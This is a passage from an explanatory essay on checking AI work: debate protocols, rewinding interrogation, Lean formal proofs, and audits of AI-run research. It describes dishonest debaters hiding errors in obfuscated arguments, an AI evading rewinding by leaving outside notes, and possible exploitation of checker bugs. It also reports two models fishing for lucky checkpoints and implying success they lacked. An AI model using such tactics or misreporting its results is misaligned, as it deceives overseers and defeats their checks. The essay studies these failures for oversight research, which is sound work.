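Debate is another way to choose which step to check. In earlier experiments where people judged debates, the judge usually read the whole exchange. In a *recursive* debate, one AI splits its claim into subclaims, its opponent picks one to dispute, and the first AI splits that one in turn. They repeat this until the disputed subclaim is one a person can easily judge. A person could then settle an argument with a million steps by checking one of them, provided the opponent can tell which subclaims are false.

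*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a case where a long argument can't be split into checks a person can do. When people debated physics problems, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. In such an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error.

Their simplest example concerns a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims it has none, divides the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't reliably tell which. If they could, they could keep halving the range until they found a factor, which is far too hard for a large enough number.

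The judge can't simply side with the debater who says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. In both cases, nearly every step the judge inspects will be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater might convince the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding an error in an ordinary proof. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. A debater can build a dishonest one without knowing where the mistake is. They choose a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the subclaim supports their answer, then defend the subclaim in the same way. After enough repetitions, they have either reached something true or assumed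 so many false things that they can defend almost anything.

Honest physics arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step. If 30 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that they are all right is 74%.

The evidence consists of worked examples, so it doesn't show how often the tactic would succeed. But Barnes and Christiano identify a more basic limit on splitting arguments. Experts are often right to be confident in conclusions they can't break into steps a layperson could follow, because their confidence comes from experience with many similar cases. An AI that has learned patterns from data may be in the same position.

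### Estimating instead of searching

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of debate so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. They released the method in 2025 and have since corrected an error in its main theorem.

One AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. A second AI, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the estimate. The prover gains only if it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and its reward depends on the size of that error.

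Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false claim with ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither AI knows which. The estimator can predict that one of the ten is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks will probably be true, so the estimate will be off by only ten percentage points. The prover gets very little reward, and the estimator has rejected the main claim without finding the false subclaim.

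Unfortunately, a dishonest estimator can use the same strategy against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can still rate each at 90% and reject the conclusion, and an honest prover can expose only a ten-point error. The method therefore requires stable arguments, whose conclusions don't depend too much on any small set of subclaims. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being changed, the conclusion changes with probability at most

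ρ × ε,

where ρ is a modest number. When all ten subclaims must be true, ρ is 10. For the claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4 whether there are 60 studies or 6,000.

The method also requires an honest prover to be able to answer every subclaim it raises. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the theorem's bound on how much more grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each step. The guarantee covers average performance over many questions, so the method can still fail on a particular one. If the only available argument is unstable, an honest prover loses despite being right. This makes the method less useful but doesn't lead it to reward false claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether real models would learn to debate honestly under these rules.

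### Rejecting fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules with a guarantee for each individual question. The first AI again splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second AI wins immediately if it can show that the argument is too fragile. Otherwise, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, so it doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

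For example, suppose the first AI claims that two-thirds of the published papers support some assumption, when in fact most do not. It must then have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. If the second AI picks at random from the two-thirds that supposedly support the assumption, it has a chance of at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

of picking a misreported one. But if the first AI claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false report could decide the outcome, so the second AI would have to check all 50.

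If the debate repeats this process through three levels, the chance of catching a lie in one run is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, so 191 runs are enough to be 95% sure of catching one. If each level has 99 subclaims, this is far less work than checking the complete argument, which would end in 99³, or about 970,000, separate judgements. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. The work needed to check fragile arguments therefore limits this whole approach, and better debate rules alone won't remove that limit.

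The theorem treats every judgement the person makes as correct. If 1% of those judgements are wrong, an honest AI has only about a 15% chance of passing all 191 runs. The rules could allow a few failures, but telling honest AIs from dishonest ones would then take more runs.

### Questioning a model that can't remember

Chen and colleagues object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, at least one of which is truthful. They instead have the verifier question a single untrusted model, and focus on robust computations, whose results wouldn't change if a small fraction of the human judgements did. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes this questioning more efficient by using the verifier's control of the computer running the model.

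The model first does the task and prepares a coded record of its working, including every human judgement that the result depends on. The verifier then saves the model's state and asks about a small part of the record. Next, it restores that state and asks about a different part. The model can't remember the earlier questions, so it can't adjust its answers to fit them. Barnes and Christiano had used a similar idea in debate, where a debater could question a saved copy of an opponent to expose inconsistent answers.

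The verifier checks that the record is consistent and compares a random sample of the recorded judgements with real ones. If a wrong result would require at least 5% of the judgements to be wrong, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong judgement. The conference organiser also needed 59 passes, which was more work than checking all 20 requirements, but here the verifier could check 59 judgements instead of a million.

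Guan and colleagues tested the method on a task that combined up to 67 million judgements about images of handwritten digits. The verifier needed a median of about 76 judgements and had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. But a small image classifier made the judgements, and the task combined them by simple majority vote, which is close to an ideal case. Preparing the record also took the prover about 60 times as long as doing the task directly.

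Rewinding fails if the model can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't reset. For example, an AI agent that can write to an outside file or send a message could leave notes about earlier questions. The verifier must also know in advance exactly how the judgements combine to produce the result, which is seldom possible for a legal opinion or a research plan.

Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This would reduce the effect of human error, but it wouldn't make a fragile argument easy to check by sampling. Suppose an argument has 1,000 essential steps and five people judge each one. Changing three judgements on the same step could still reverse the conclusion, and a small sample of the 5,000 judgements would almost certainly miss those three. For mathematical steps of this kind, Brown-Cohen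 and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check in full, and using debate only for the claims that need human judgement.

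## What changes when a computer does the checking?

A computer can check every step of an argument, so it can catch a mistake that someone who samples the steps could miss. In 2026, this let mathematicians confirm an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, before anyone could explain why it worked. But the approach needs a question that people can state exactly, or an answer that a program can reproduce. Few judgements about open-ended research, or about whether a plan is safe, meet either condition.

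### How a proof assistant works

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checking takes so many steps that people generally use software called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013.

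A Lean user writes the statement of a theorem and its proof as computer code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. Users can cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions.

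A formal proof is therefore a certificate for its statement. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether it comes from a student or a brilliant AI. Applying them takes no mathematical talent, and good writing doesn't affect the result.

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work for everyday use. Hales estimates that the one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines that AI had generated in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to check their own papers.

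### What people still have to check

When Lean accepts a proof, it confirms the formal statement, but someone still has to decide whether that statement says what they meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The post's two-line Lean version looks right but is false because it allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any attempted proof.

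That mistake is fairly harmless because it blocks the proof. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required a to be greater than 0 and less than 1, no whole number would qualify. Lean would then accept a very short proof that establishes nothing about Fermat's problem.

The definitions behind a statement can contain the same kind of mistake. According to the post, one formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions that matter are in about 5,600 lines, and the blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

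The post treats the proof's existence as the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is a good argument against accidental slips, because if a definition described the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. But the proof doesn't rule out a definition so broad that it covers every group, since that would make the theorem easier to prove.

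Sometimes the formal proof is of a different result from the one the paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

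The checker could also be faulty. Lean has had the kind of bug that can let a false proof through, and an AI whose reward depends on getting proofs accepted might learn to exploit one. People also have to be careful when running AI-written code. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its Fermat proof, he opened it in an isolated environment in case the code was harmful. His computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine powerful enough to compile it.

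### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. Reading one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, a person would need about 24 years to finish it.

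People had to read very little of the code to know what it proved. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of its files, shows that two of the 175,187 contain the whole claim. The statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude chose its wording.

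The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, on four grounds:

- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's.
- Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

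Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, if standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run malicious code.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that his own checks confirmed the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets users add assumptions, so a file that simply assumed the hypothesis would also compile. A second, independently written kernel then checked the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. The same kernel took less than 28 minutes to check the exported proof, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

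A person who checked that many items and averaged only one mistake per million would still have about a 77% chance of making at least one.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose AI had found the proof. Claude only helped to run standard programs, and other people got the same results, so this conflict of interest is much less serious than it would be if Claude had been giving its opinion of the proof.

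### Knowing that it is true and knowing why

After the checks, mathematicians were certain of the result but had little idea why it holds. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two smaller estimates. It doesn't prove the main inequality, but reduces it to 13 further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader can follow the outline but has to rely on Lean for the central part.

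On 25 November, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein reported the next day that it had passed all his checks, including six kernels. Sernau's team also posted a "readable edition" of about 300,000 lines, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow.

Models trained to write legible maths solutions solved fewer problems, but an AI can rewrite a formal proof without introducing an unnoticed error. Lean checks the new version against the same statement and rejects it if a step is broken.

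Whether people need to know why an answer is right depends on what they plan to do with it. A mathematician can use the Riemann hypothesis in another proof without understanding Alpöge's proof, but needs to know what makes his method work to extend it to a new problem. A developer who receives a new training method from an AI usually needs to know why it works, because they need to know when it might fail.

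### A check without a formal proof

Some answers need no formal proof because a program can use them to reproduce known data. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used in digital signatures. Each curve came from a 20-byte number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until it found a curve it could break. In the best-known story, which was more innocent, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had made the seeds by scrambling a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

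In October 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude about the seeds without mentioning this story. It found the answer in less than half an hour, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes a program he wrote to check this. It starts the generator at a given second, cuts its output into 20-byte pieces and keeps those that produce a valid curve. If the clock is set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd piece is the seed for P-256, one of the NIST curves. In all, six starting times produce ten published seeds.

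This could hardly be a coincidence. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, so even with 10,000 pieces for each second, the generator could produce only about 6 × 10¹¹ candidates. There are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible seeds, so the chance of finding an unrelated seed among the candidates is less than one in 10³⁶. Anyone can run the program to check the answer without trusting Claude or knowing how it found it.

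Valsorda's program produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and he doesn't know why the others are missing. The program also can't show by itself that the curves have no backdoor. For that, Valsorda argues that the NSA had too few seeds to choose from. One suspected attack needed about 2⁷⁰ possible seeds, but the agency would have had only about 2³⁰, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 valid candidates. The argument is convincing, but a person has to follow it, because running the program again would not settle the matter.

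### Research results that need a person to judge them

Even when a program can measure an AI's success, the measurement may not support what the AI says about it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises a study in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

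Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, so even a useless method had more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. If a method has no effect and scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average.

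An overseer could expose this by running the method again, but might not think to. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. Both also exaggerated how new their ideas were, mostly by leaving things out, and rerunning the code can't reveal that an idea is old. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes it less useful.

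Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied how AI agents handle research with no target score. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

Here the problem was the conclusions the agent drew from its results. In one project, it tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. A reviewer called this "a huge leap". Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results, and the agent supplied code to reproduce them all. But repeating the experiments would have confirmed the results without correcting the bad inference.

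Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models may also do better. But this kind of checking is a lot of work. It took days, by people who had spent months on the same question. Ordinary peer review takes less work but is unreliable. The NeurIPS experiment with two committees suggested that about half the accepted papers would be rejected if the process were repeated.

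An AI reviewer might eventually help. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the experts' objections. Kirgis and colleagues see this as a sign of a generator–verifier gap in AI research. But they acknowledge that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

### Testing whether people understand the work

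If people can't check every result, a developer could at least make sure that someone understands what its AI systems have produced. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes making this a condition for building further on the work. Independent auditors would choose an experiment or a change to a system, study it, and question the responsible staff at short notice in something like an oral exam.

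The staff would explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They could use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. At least one of them would need to thoroughly understand each important part of the design, code and research process. They wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the industry generally understands. If they failed, the developer would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work until they had fixed the problem.

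Auditors could examine only a sample. If a share f of all work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes 17 random audits if 25% of the work would fail, and 90 if 5% would. Random audits could therefore reveal a general loss of understanding but would easily miss one dangerous component, so the proposal lets auditors target work that looks risky.

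Understanding a piece of work is also different from knowing that it is right. Staff could explain a design well and still miss a backdoor in the code, or sincerely repeat a plausible but false explanation they learned from the AI. Conversely, the Riemann proof would probably have failed such an audit in its first week, even though its correctness was beyond serious doubt. I think the audits make most sense for work that has no stronger check.

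### Can a computer check whether a plan is safe?

Some oversight questions do allow a stronger check. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, engineers build a model of the system in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then test whether the real software behaves the same way. The proof covers only the model, so the tests have to catch any difference between the model and the software. A developer could similarly try to prove that an AI agent's permissions never give it access to a particular file.

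For other questions, nobody can prove the answer, but an overseer can check it by reproducing the result. For example, the overseer can run a model again to see whether it gets the reported score, or follow an AI's instructions to see whether a security hole is real.

"Is this plan safe?" is usually neither kind of question. To prove that a plan is safe, someone would first have to define safety. They might be able to do that for a narrow rule, such as "the plan never sends customer data outside the company". But a definition of serious harm would have to cover everything people care about protecting. Even the Hodge conjecture, whose meaning mathematicians already agree on, took more than 10,000 lines to state.

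A proof would also need a model of how the world would respond to the plan, and the plan could fail because of something the model left out. An overseer can't just run the plan to find out, because the first run might do the damage. A simulation avoids that danger but can leave out the same things as the model.

A weak definition is especially risky when an AI searches through many plans, for the same reason that a flawed checker selected worse programs when it had too many candidates. Developers can still prove narrow limits, such as that an agent has no route to the internet. A person then has fewer risks to consider, but still has to judge what the plan would do within those limits.
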